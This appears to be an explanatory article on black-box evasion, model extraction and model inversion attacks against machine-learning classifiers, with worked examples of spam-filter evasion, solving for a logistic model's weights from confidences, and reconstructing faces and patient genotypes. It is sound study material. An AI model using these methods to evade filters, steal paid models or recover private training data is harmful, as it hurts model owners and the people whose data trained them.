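# How black-box evasion, model extraction and model inversion share techniques

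## Three attacks on a model that can only be queried

Many companies train a machine-learning model on their own data, keep it on their own computers, and let customers send inputs and read predictions, often for a fee per query. An outsider with only a customer's access can still attack such a model, called here the target model. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. In model extraction, also called model stealing, the attacker uses the model's answers to build a copy of it. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs what the training data looked like, for instance the face of someone whose photographs were used to train a face-recognition system.

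Evasion, extraction and inversion share more techniques than their usual classification suggests. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes evasion as a violation of integrity, and extraction and data reconstruction as violations of privacy. Most surveys also treat the attacks separately, which Wang and Luan (2026) criticise in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*. An attacker may train a local stand-in for the target (a surrogate model), estimate the slope of the target's output by comparing answers to nearby queries, locate the boundary where the predicted class changes, or generate inputs when no real data are available. Each of these techniques has been used in more than one of the three attacks. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) already described extraction as a stepping stone to both evasion and inversion. How much a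 stolen copy helps with the next attack depends on what the attacker can see and what the attacker has at the start.

### The classifier and its gradient

Take a model that sorts images into $K$ classes. The input $x$ is a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The target model $f$ computes a raw score $s_k(x)$, or logit, for every class, and a function called the softmax turns these into confidences that are positive and add up to one:

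$$f_k(x)=\frac{e^{s_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j(x)}}$$

The predicted class, written $\hat y_f(x)$ below, is the one with the highest confidence. A loss function measures how badly the output fits a given label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $L(f(x),y)=-\log f_y(x)$, which is zero when $f_y(x)=1$ and grows without limit as $f_y(x)$ falls towards zero.

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss on labelled examples. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and examine how the loss changes with the input. The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises with that value.

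Someone with white-box access, meaning full access to the weights and gradients, can compute the input gradient exactly by backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses. Someone with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs and sees nothing else. (NIST reserves "white-box" for an even better informed attacker, who also knows the training data, and calls the cases in between "gray-box".)

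### Three optimisation problems

The evasion attacker starts from an input $x$ with true class $y$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),y)$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ on the size of $\delta$ keeps the altered input, called an adversarial example, close to the original. A common measure of size is the largest change to any pixel value. The attack succeeds if the model no longer predicts $y$. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to predict a particular wrong class $c$, and minimises $L(f(x+\delta),c)$ under the same bound.

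*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on the output. The model's score is a weighted sum of $n$ input values, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. If every input value moves by $\varepsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. This effect grows with $n$, even though no value moves by more than $\varepsilon$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 raises the score by about a thousand times the average magnitude of a weight.

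Neural networks are often close to linear over short distances. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues relies on this and takes a single step to increase the loss $L$, changing the input $x$ to $x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a step of $\varepsilon = 0.25$ (with pixel values from 0 to 1) raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple softmax classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network.

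Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote evasion as the maximisation above and attacked it with many small gradient steps, pulling the input back inside the bound after each one. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients will do much better. If so, a black-box attacker's main disadvantage is not having the gradient. Their results give a rough idea of how much this matters. A network they had trained to resist attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack and 64% against black-box attacks that used examples made on other models. Later black-box methods improved on the ones used here.

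For the extraction attacker the unknown is a whole model, the copy $g$. The aim is to make it disagree with the target as rarely as possible on inputs drawn from some distribution $D$:

$$\min_{g}\ \Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\hat y_g(x)\neq\hat y_f(x)\big]$$

A count of disagreements has no useful gradient, so the attacker usually queries the target on a collection of inputs, treats the answers as labels, and trains $g$ on them with the cross-entropy. The choice of $D$ matters because a copy can do well on test data that resemble the training data and poorly on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, or the reverse. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement on both.

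The most demanding version of model extraction requires the copy to match the original's output on every possible input. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) calls this functionally equivalent extraction. Queries alone cannot narrow down the original weights any further, because different weights can produce the same outputs. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes no output.

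The inversion attacker picks a class $c$, say one person in a face-recognition system, and looks for an input that the model scores highly for that class. Searching over raw pixels gives poor results on large colour images, so most recent attacks search through a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture. The attacker trains $G$ on public images or downloads one. In the general form given by Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, a survey of the field, the problem is

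$$\min_{z}\ L(f(G(z)),c)+\lambda R(z)$$

where $R$ penalises implausible images and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Minimising the first term is the same as maximising the confidence for class $c$. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, introduced the use of confidence values for this purpose. The result is normally a representative of the class. As NIST points out, inversion of this kind yields images that resemble the training data in meaning and does not directly recover the training records.

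Targeted evasion and inversion use the same loss on the same model and differ only in where they search. Evasion searches a small ball around a given image, while inversion searches the set of plausible images. An image of static that the model confidently labels as a certain person can serve as an adversarial example, but it is useless as a reconstruction because it doesn't resemble the person. Inversion uses the generator and the penalty largely to keep the search away from such images, but this doesn't always work. Fang and colleagues describe reconstructions that receive high confidence from the target model but score poorly on a second model.

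This is why high confidence from the target cannot count as success in inversion. Researchers usually check whether a second classifier, trained on the same private data but with a different architecture, also recognises the reconstruction. They may also measure the distance between the reconstruction and the real images in the second classifier's feature space. An evasion attacker doesn't need this check, because the goal is only to make the target give a wrong answer.

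In extraction, unlike evasion and inversion, the attacker owns the copy being trained, so they can compute its gradients directly and use the target only to label queries. The target's gradient becomes useful only when the attacker wants to design those queries, and they can then estimate it with methods from evasion.

### What the attacker sees and holds

Results from papers on black-box attacks are hard to compare because the papers make very different assumptions about the attacker. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 evasion attacks by the assumptions each one makes. The same scheme works almost unchanged for extraction and inversion.

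Some attackers can't query the target before the final attempt. Someone who writes malware to get past a victim's scanner, for example, may have no chance to test it on that scanner and must then work entirely with local models. Even when an attacker can query the target, price, rate limits or the fear of detection may cap the number of queries. This cap is called the query budget.

The next factor is how much each answer reveals. For example, an attacker might submit a photograph of a fox to a classifier with five animal classes, then submit the same photograph with a few pixels slightly brighter.

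| Type of answer | Original photograph | Brighter photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | fox | fox |
| Top-2 | fox 0.620, dog 0.210 | fox 0.600, dog 0.230 |
| Full confidence vector | fox 0.620, dog 0.210, wolf 0.120, cat 0.040, rabbit 0.010 | fox 0.600, dog 0.230, wolf 0.120, cat 0.035, rabbit 0.015 |

The attacker can't tell from the hard labels which way to change the picture. The top-2 answers show that the loss for "fox" rose from 0.478 to 0.511, so brightening those pixels helps an evasion attack, and that "dog" is the most likely wrong classification. An attacker trying to invert the class "rabbit" can't use the top-2 answers, because "rabbit" is not in them. The full vector shows that the confidence for "rabbit" rose by half, so the attacker can keep changing the picture in that direction. For extraction, a hard label among five classes carries at most 2.3 bits of information,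 while the full vector supplies four independent numbers per query.

Hard labels are still useful. The attacker can keep brightening until the label changes from "fox" to "dog", which locates a point on the decision boundary. Repeating this at many places reveals the boundary's shape, but it takes far more queries.

Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best hard-label evasion attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with full confidence vectors almost always succeeded. Attacks that use top-k answers should fall in between. Many commercial services return such answers (Suya and colleagues cite Google's Cloud Vision and Clarifai), yet only one of the 164 attacks was designed for them. When Suya and colleagues built a stronger attack for services that return the top label and its confidence, a hard-label attack that ignored the confidence still outperformed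 it in most cases. Extra information cannot hurt an attacker in principle, so this result seems to reflect a gap in the methods of the time rather than a limitation of top-k answers.

Extraction can be much less sensitive to the same restriction when the attacker already has plenty of suitable images. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures by querying it with about 1.3 million images from ImageNet, a public collection in 1,000 classes. They measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the model's five highest-ranked. The larger of their two copies reached 94.26% when the target returned all 1,000 confidences and 94.21% when it returned only the five highest.

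The last part of the scheme is auxiliary data, which the attacker holds before the attack. Suya and colleagues separate the quality of these data, meaning how far they overlap with the target's training data in content and labels, from their quantity, meaning whether there are enough to train a useful model. They found no evasion attack that assumed plenty of data with little or partial overlap, although anyone who can download images from the internet may have exactly that. Most inversion attacks also assume that the attacker has favourable data, namely images from the same distribution as the private ones, according to *Breaking the Black-Box* (2024).

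An attacker with no data may still download a pretrained model whose training data was much like the target's, and so benefit from the overlap. Suya and colleagues therefore classify such an attacker by the quality of the data used to train the downloaded model.

Inversion papers such as *Breaking the Black-Box* often use "black-box" only for attackers who see confidence scores, and call access to hard labels alone "label-only". Here, "black-box" covers both.

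### Accuracy and fidelity

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, which is how often its labels match the true ones, from its fidelity, which is how often they match the target's, right or wrong. Here are three invented copies of the animal classifier, tested on five photographs.

| True label | Target | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
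| fox | fox | fox | fox | fox |
| dog | dog | dog | dog | wolf |
| wolf | dog | dog | wolf | wolf |
| cat | cat | cat | cat | rabbit |
| rabbit | cat | cat | rabbit | rabbit |
| **Accuracy** | 60% | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| **Fidelity** | – | 100% | 60% | 20% |

Copy B is the better classifier and would suit a thief who wants a free substitute for the service. Copy A reproduces the target's mistakes, so it would suit someone planning a further attack. Copy C is exactly as accurate as the target but agrees with it on only one photograph in five.

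On real data, accuracy and fidelity tend to rise and fall together, because two accurate models agree wherever both are right. In the Instagram experiment, Jagielski and colleagues also trained a model on ordinary ImageNet labels without querying the target. It reached 95.11% top-5 fidelity, against 96.24% for the copy trained on the target's full answers. A high fidelity score on natural images is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has copied anything specific to the target.

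Agreement drops sharply on inputs that are not natural images. In another experiment, the same researchers had a target label a set of small pictures of clothing, then trained ten copies on those labels, varying only the random choices made during training. The copies agreed with one another on 93.4% of test images, but on only 67.1% of adversarial examples made against the target and 60.2% of random noise inputs. Where the copies disagree, their answers depend on the random choices made in training rather than on the target, so no copy made this way can be relied on to match the target there.

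The 67.1% agreement on adversarial examples is the worrying figure for someone who wants to use a copy for evasion. Jagielski and colleagues argue that with higher fidelity, more adversarial examples made on the copy transfer, meaning they also work against the target. Suya and colleagues think the copy only has to share the target's weak spots, which they expect to be easier to capture than its behaviour over the whole input space. The figure does not settle the disagreement, because it measures agreement on examples made against the target, while an evasion attacker needs examples made on the copy to fool the target.

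## 2005 to 2012: evading a filter without learning all of it

The question of how much an attacker must know about a model to evade it dates from research on spam filters. Earlier work had assumed that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped this assumption and asked how much a spammer must find out by experiment. According to Lowd's *Research*, the project began at Microsoft Research in the summer of 2004 with a study of how spammers pad their messages with "good words" to defeat filters.

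### The cheapest message that gets through

The spammer in this work sends test messages to an account behind the filter and sees which ones it blocks, which amounts to black-box access with hard labels. Write $f(x)=1$ if the filter flags message $x$ as spam and $f(x)=0$ if it lets the message pass. The spammer has an ideal sales pitch $x^a$, which the filter flags, and a cost function $a(x)$ that measures how much worse $x$ would serve. They also start with one message that passes. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that passes:

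$$\mathrm{MAC}(f,a)=\min_{x:\,f(x)=0}a(x)$$

Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers learnable, under a given family of cost functions, if some algorithm always finds a message of minimal cost with a limited number of queries. That number may grow only polynomially with the number of features and with the space needed to write down the classifier and the starting messages. If the algorithm is guaranteed only to find a message that costs at most $k$ times the minimum, the family is $k$-learnable.

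Under this definition of "learnable", the spammer needs to find only one good message, whereas ordinary learning theory requires a model that is right on most inputs from some distribution. The spammer therefore doesn't need a copy of the filter, but finding that one message can still be hard. If a filter passes only two of all possible messages, and the spammer starts with the one less useful to them, finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exponentially long search.

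Linear classifiers are much easier to evade. A linear filter flags $x$ when the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ exceeds a threshold $T$, and the distance $|w\cdot x-T|$ is the gap. Suppose that the cost also adds up feature by feature, at a price $a_i$ for each unit by which feature $i$ departs from the ideal message. The spammer then does best to change a single feature, the one with the highest ratio $|w_i|/a_i$. Here is an example with three features and a gap of 6:

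| Feature | Weight | Cost per unit | Weight ÷ cost | Change needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 12 |

Mixing changes doesn't help, because changing feature 1 lowers the score by 2 per unit of cost and changing any other feature lowers it by less. The spammer only needs to know which feature has the highest ratio. If the third weight were 7 instead of 2, its ratio would be 1.75 and the best plan would still be to change feature 1 at a cost of 3. A copy of the filter with that wrong weight would misclassify many messages but work just as well for planning this evasion.

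To find the best feature from labels alone, Lowd and Meek's algorithm first looks for a sign witness, a pair of inputs that differ in one feature and receive different labels. In the example, suppose the threshold is 20, the ideal message (4, 4, 3) scores 26, and the attacker knows that (0, 0, 0) passes. The attacker changes the features of the flagged message one at a time to match the passing one, so the label must flip at some point. Here the first change flips it, because (0, 4, 3) scores 10, so feature 1 has a positive weight. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no label, so the attacker can treat this weight as 1 and measure the others against it.

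The attacker then searches along each feature. The attacker repeatedly halves the interval between 0 and 4 and finds that the label flips where feature 1 equals 2.5. The attacker moves one unit further, to (1.5, 4, 3), and raises feature 2 until the filter flags the message again. This takes 4 units, so the second weight is a quarter of the first. Raising feature 3 instead takes 2 units, so its weight is half the first. Each search doubles its step until the label flips and then repeatedly halves the interval, so even high precision takes few queries.

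Dividing the relative weights (1, 0.25, 0.5) by the costs gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so changing feature 1 has the most effect per unit of cost. A final search from the ideal message leads to (2.5, 4, 3), which passes the filter at a cost of 3. For any linear classifier with continuous features, the method can find a message whose cost is as close to the minimum as the attacker likes.

This algorithm finds out more than the attack requires. It estimates almost every weight, ignoring only those too small to give the best ratio, and so the attacker ends up with most of a copy. For a linear model this is cheap, since a model with $n$ features has only $n+1$ numbers to find. (Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic models, which have equally simple boundaries, in 2016.)

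### Words that are present or absent

Line searches don't work on a filter that only checks whether each word occurs in a message. Lowd and Meek proved that with such Boolean features, even deciding whether a given feature has a sign witness is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would solve every problem in NP efficiently.

The proof uses a filter in which all the weights are whole numbers except one, which is between 0 and 1. If the threshold is also a whole number, the word with the fractional weight can change the label only when the weights of the other words in the message add up to exactly the threshold. Suppose the other words in the filter have weights of 3, 5 and 9. With a threshold of 8 the word can matter, because 3 + 5 = 8, but with a threshold of 10 it never does. Finding out whether the word can matter therefore means deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add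 up to a given total, which is a classic NP-complete problem. The problem is just as hard when the numbers are known, so white-box access wouldn't remove the difficulty.

A spammer can get around the filter if every added or removed word counts equally. They start from a legitimate message and list the word changes that separate it from their ideal spam. They undo any change the message doesn't need to pass the filter, and replace any two changes with a single new one if the message still passes. When neither step is possible, the message differs from the ideal spam by at most twice the minimum number of word changes needed to pass.

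To see why, suppose the search has stopped at ten changes although four entirely different ones would have been enough. The best of the four must supply at least a quarter of the required drop in score. Any eight of the ten supply less than the whole drop, since otherwise the other two would be unnecessary. If those eight are divided into four pairs, at least one pair must supply less than a quarter. The search could therefore have replaced that pair with the best of the four, so it would not have stopped.

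The spammer succeeds here without learning the sign of every weight, let alone its size. Lowd and Meek tried the method on two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand. The filters used almost 290,000 features. The simulated spammer could change only words from one of three lists, which contained 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, and 1,000 random English words. Lowd and Meek ran each combination of filter and list 1,000 times.

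| Filter | Word list | Words changed, median (maximum) | Cost relative to minimum, median | Queries, median (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary | 23 (723) | 1.136 | 261,000 (6,472,000) |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 (761) | 1.105 | 25,000 (656,000) |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 (759) | 1.120 | 23,000 (755,000) |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary | 10 (49) | 1.167 | 119,000 (646,000) |
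| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 12 (72) | 1.108 | 10,000 (95,000) |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 (64) | 1.158 | 9,000 (78,000) |

The worst result in every row was 1.5 times the minimum, within the guaranteed factor of two. A spammer who could work with 1,000 words out of 290,000 features did nearly as well as one with the whole dictionary, and used about a tenth of the queries. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because it had more large weights, so a few well-chosen words were enough.

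These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy in which the spammer never found a first sign witness. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to get past this by starting from another pair of messages. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle, since even 9,000 test emails is a lot for disguising one message. However, Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they thought that knowledge of spam could reduce the number considerably.

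### Evasion without a copy

Evasion and extraction both take few queries against linear classifiers, so it is hard to tell from them whether evasion needs less knowledge. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues studied a family that is much harder to copy in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) and the longer *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2012). It consists of every classifier that divides the inputs into two classes, at least one of them convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the class stays inside it. The family includes linear classifiers, filters that flag a message only when it fails several linear tests at once, and anomaly detectors that accept whatever lies inside a sphere.

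The first case is a convex flagged class, with the same additive cost as before. With two features, the inputs within cost $C$ of the ideal message form a diamond, and with three they form an octahedron. With $n$ features the shape has $2n$ corners, each reached by using all of $C$ to move one feature up or down. If the filter flags every corner, it must also flag everything between them, because the flagged class is convex. No message in the shape passes, so the minimal cost is at least $C$. If any corner passes, the attacker has a message that works at cost $C$. At most $2n$ queries therefore show whether the minimal cost lies above or below $C$, and the attacker can narrow the range by repeatedly trying a value between the current bounds.

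Nelson and colleagues call this multi-line search. Suppose the attacker applies it to the three-feature filter above and tries a cost of 4. Lowering feature 2 by 4 units gives a score of 22, and lowering feature 3 by 1 unit gives 24, so the filter flags both. Lowering feature 1 by 2 units gives 18, which passes. The attacker can stop testing features 2 and 3, because convexity means that smaller changes to them will fail too. The attacker then searches only along feature 1, and the cost approaches 3. The attacker never measures the weights of features 2 and 3 and knows only that changing either feature alone would cost more than 4.

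With 1,000 features, initial bounds a factor of 1,000 apart and a tolerance of 10%, the search takes seven rounds, so at most 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee success in this case with fewer than 1,000 queries. A refined version of the search follows one direction for several steps before checking the others. When the required precision is high, it needs fewer queries in the worst case than Lowd and Meek's algorithm, even on linear classifiers.

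When the passing class is convex, checking the diamond's corners isn't enough, because the class may touch the diamond in the middle of a face. Nelson and colleagues use random walks inside the passing class and repeatedly cut away parts that cannot contain a message closer to the attacker's original. This takes roughly $n^5$ queries, which is polynomial but comes to $10^{15}$ for 1,000 features, more than any attacker could send.

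Copying a convex class can take far more queries. Goyal and Rademacher (2009), in *Learning convex bodies is hard*, proved this with the same diamond, which has $2^n$ faces in $n$ dimensions. They attach a pyramid to some of the faces, low enough that the solid stays convex whichever faces they choose. A query can reveal at most whether one face carries a pyramid, so after polynomially many queries an attacker knows almost nothing about most faces. Because the pyramids take up little volume, they combine many such solids into one of higher dimension, which magnifies the differences until any two members of the family barely overlap. Learning a convex body in $d$ dimensions to within a relative error $\eta$ then takes at least $2^{\Omega(\sqrt{d/\eta})}$ queries.

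The same solids show that an attacker can evade a filter without extracting it. Suppose that a filter flags exactly the inputs inside one of them and that the ideal message is at the centre. The pyramids don't extend past the diamond's corners in the direction of any single feature, and they never affect the size of the smallest change that evades the filter. An attacker can therefore check the corners and evade the filter with almost the smallest possible change by moving the message just outside one of them, without knowing anything about the pyramids.

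Nelson and colleagues explain the difference by considering the classifiers consistent with the query answers so far. An extraction attacker must keep querying until these classifiers agree almost everywhere, but an evasion attacker can stop once a single input is a near-optimal evasion for all of them, however much they disagree elsewhere. So a proof that a model is hard to copy does not show that it is hard to evade.

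A copy still has an advantage, because the attacker can reuse it. Multi-line search must start again for every new message and cost function, while an attacker who has learned the exact parameters can work out further evasions without any queries. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies an attacker who must finish querying before choosing changes for all inputs at once. On a toy task with two parallel lines of data, two binary searches are enough to attack a straight-line classifier, however many examples it was trained on. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example, so its boundary depends on local detail everywhere. To do nearly as well against it as a white-box attacker, an attacker needs a number of queries that grows in proportion to the number of training examples. Evading a model on many inputs can therefore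 require learning much of what a copy would contain.

### Why deep networks remain unsettled

The guarantee of multi-line search depends on convexity, and a deep network's classes need not be convex. A network may flag every corner of the diamond but let through a region of inputs between them. The attacker can still use any corner that passes, but no longer knows whether another input that passes is much closer to the original.

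The guarantee also depends on how the attacker measures cost. Adding up the changes to all features suits a spammer who counts words, but work on images usually limits the largest change to any pixel, or the ordinary straight-line distance. A ball of either kind bulges out beyond the faces of the diamond, so the corners no longer settle what happens inside it. For straight-line distance and a convex flagged class, Nelson and colleagues proved that getting within a factor $1+\tau$ of the minimal cost takes, in the worst case, at least

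$$\left(\frac{(1+\tau)^2}{(1+\tau)^2-1}\right)^{(n-2)/2}$$

queries. With 100 features, that is about 1.3 million for a factor of two and about $10^{37}$ for a factor of 1.1. They found exponential growth for the largest-change measure as well, for any factor below two.

This difficulty already appears in two dimensions with straight boundaries. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) showed that querying the four corners of a diamond around an input is enough to tell whether any change within the diamond evades the classifier, but no fixed number of queries is always enough for a circle. If a small margin of error is acceptable, the attacker can instead query the corners of a polygon slightly larger than the circle. These are worst-case results about finding or ruling out the smallest change, but someone attacking an image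 classifier usually needs only some change within a fixed limit, which may be much easier to find.

Głuch and Urbanke's theory doesn't settle the matter for deep networks either. Each yes-or-no answer at most doubles the number of plans an attacker can choose between. If the best single plan works against only one in a million of the models that training might have produced, reliable success therefore requires about 20 queries. But if one plan works against half of them, the theory guarantees almost no protection. The guarantee for a given deep network depends on how much separately trained networks have in common, which has to be measured.

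The separation's other claim, that extraction is hard, is just as uncertain for deep networks. Goyal and Rademacher's bound applies to a family of solids built to be hard to learn. A deep network has a finite list of weights, and researchers have since recovered some networks' exact weights from labels alone. The bound also measures error by volume, but an attacker may be content with a copy that agrees with the target on natural inputs, which make up a tiny part of the input space. The theory therefore gives neither an efficient way to find near-minimal evasions of deep networks nor a proof that copying them is hard.

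## 2014 to 2016: copying a model in order to invert it

The first black-box inversion attacks on face recognisers needed as many queries for each new face as for the last, a drawback they shared with multi-line search. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues measured how many queries an attacker could save by copying the model and then inverting the copy.

### Guessing a patient's genes

The term "model inversion" comes from a medical privacy paper, *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014). Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied a linear model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from age, height, weight, medical history and the variants of two genes. The attacker knows a patient's actual dose and some or all of the other details, and wants to find out which variants the patient carries. The attacker can also query the model, and knows how large its errors usually are and how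 common each variant is.

The attack simply tries every possibility. Suppose that a patient takes 38 mg a week, that everything except one gene is known, and that the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg. The attacker queries the model once for each version of the gene, scores each prediction by its closeness to the real dose, and multiplies the score by the frequency of that version. With invented numbers:

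| Version of the gene | Frequency | Predicted dose | Closeness | Frequency × closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/A | 0.30 | 20 mg | 0.080 | 0.024 |
| A/G | 0.40 | 30 mg | 0.607 | 0.243 |
| G/G | 0.30 | 40 mg | 0.969 | 0.291 |

The attacker guesses G/G, although A/G is more common.

On real patient data, this attack predicted which version of the gene VKORC1 a patient had with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common version. A model trained to predict the gene did only about five percentage points better. For the other gene, CYP2C9, neither method beat the 75% accuracy of always guessing the most common version. The attack on VKORC1 was only three points more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, so it mostly exploited a general link between dose and genes.

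### From genes to faces

There are too many possible photographs to try them all. The face images in the 2015 study by Fredrikson and colleagues had 92 by 112 pixels, so even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be $2^{10{,}304}$ candidates. Their attack uses gradient descent instead. It starts from a black image and repeatedly adjusts all the pixels to raise the model's confidence that the image shows a chosen person.

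They tried this on three networks trained to recognise 40 people from seven photographs of each. The simplest, a softmax model, has no hidden layers. It has one weight per pixel for each person $k$ and applies the softmax to the 40 scores $s_k(x)=w_k\cdot x+b_k$. With white-box access, reconstructing a face from this model took 1.4 seconds and 5.6 gradient steps on average. Crowd workers then saw each reconstruction beside five photographs and had to pick the one showing the same person or say that none did. They were right 75% of the time, compared with just under 20% for random guessing. Reconstructions from the two networks with hidden layers were blurrier and took thousands of steps.

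An attacker without access to the gradient can estimate it by nudging each pixel up and down and comparing the two confidences. Each estimate takes about $2\times 10{,}304=20{,}608$ queries, or 24 minutes at 70 milliseconds per query. For the softmax model, the resulting faces looked identical to those from the white-box attack. For the other two networks, Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that one reconstruction would take 50 to 80 days.

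### Solving for the weights

Tramèr and colleagues showed that confidence values also make simple models very cheap to copy. A logistic model, which separates two classes, has $d$ weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and returns the confidence

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Rearranging gives

$$\ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}=w\cdot x+b$$

The attacker chose $x$ and can compute the left side from the answer, so each query supplies one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns. As long as no equation follows from the others, $d+1$ queries are enough to solve for all of them. Here is a case with two inputs:

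| Query | Confidence | $\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | $b=0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | $w_1+b=2.5$ |
| (1, 1) | 0.8176 | 1.5 | $w_1+w_2+b=1.5$ |

The solution is $w_1=2$, $w_2=-1$ and $b=0.5$. All three confidences are above one half, so an attacker who saw only hard labels would have received the same one three times and learned very little.

On a set of standard two-class problems, this method needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with their targets on every tested input. At the prices Google then charged, that came to less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of inputs, however much data the owner paid to train on. (With hard labels alone, Lowd and Meek's line searches needed about 2,050 queries on average.)

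Some services reveal even more per query by offering counterfactual explanations, which tell a customer the closest input that would have received a different decision. That input is also a minimal evasion of the classifier. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that one counterfactual is enough to recover a linear model if the service uses a differentiable measure of distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, for example, the shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the path's direction reveals the ratios between all the weights. If the service instead measures distance by adding up the changes to each feature, the closest input may differ in only one feature, as it did for the spammer in Lowd and Meek's work, and the number of queries needed grows with the number of features.

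For some models, extraction alone also exposes training data. Kernel logistic regression stores some of its training examples and scores each new input by its similarity to them, so the stored examples are among the unknowns an attacker solves for. Tramèr and colleagues built such a model around 20 handwritten digits of 64 pixels each. These 1,280 pixel values made up most of its 1,490 unknowns, and solving 50,000 equations produced images that resembled individual stored digits. Most models don't store their training examples this way, so an attacker who has copied such a model must still invert it.

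### Forty faces from one copy

Tramèr and colleagues combined extraction and inversion in an attack on the softmax face recogniser from the 2015 study. It has 412,160 weights, one per pixel (10,304) for each of 40 people. They sent it 41,216 queries, all chosen in advance, and fitted a copy to the answers by gradient descent. The copy's confidence vectors differed from the original's by about 0.001 (half the sum of the absolute differences) on both test faces and random inputs. White-box inversion of the copy produced faces that looked the same as those from the original.

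| Method | Queries, one face | Time, one face | Queries, 40 faces | Time, 40 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct black-box inversion | 20,600 | 24 minutes | 800,000 | 16 hours |
| Extraction, then inversion | 41,216 | 10 hours | 41,216 | 10 hours |

Copying the model first doubled the number of queries needed to recover a single face, but cut the number needed for all 40 by a factor of about 20, because inverting the copy requires no further queries to the target. The attacker could also send all the extraction queries in one batch, whereas an attacker inverting the target directly must wait for each gradient before choosing the next queries.

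The general rule is simple. If making a copy costs $Q$ queries once, and the copy saves $s$ queries each time the attacker uses it, then it pays for itself when the number of uses $n$ satisfies

$$n>\frac{Q}{s}$$

Here $Q$ is 41,216 and $s$ is the total number of queries in a direct attack on one face, 20,608 before rounding. Recovering two faces takes the same number of queries either way, and the copy needs fewer from the third face onwards. It saves time only from around the 27th face, because fitting the copy took 10 hours and the queries would add most of another hour.

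A copy saves fewer queries per use when it sometimes fails. Suppose a direct evasion attack takes 1,000 queries per image, and adversarial examples made on a copy fool the target 30% of the time. The attacker uses one query to test each example and falls back on the direct attack if it fails, so the copy saves 299 queries per image on average. If making the copy took 30,000 queries, it will on average have saved more than that by the 101st image.

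### Why the softmax model was an easy case

The factor of 20 depends heavily on how one counts the queries for direct inversion. The figure of 20,600 queries per face covers a single gradient, while the white-box attack on this model took 5.6 steps on average. If the black-box attack needs as many steps, each face takes about 115,000 queries, and copying the model takes fewer queries even for a single face. But every answer contains the confidences for all 40 people, and every search starts from the same black image, so the queries for one person's first gradient could also supply everyone else's.

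In fact, those queries already reveal the whole model. Dividing one confidence by another removes the denominator that they share in the softmax:

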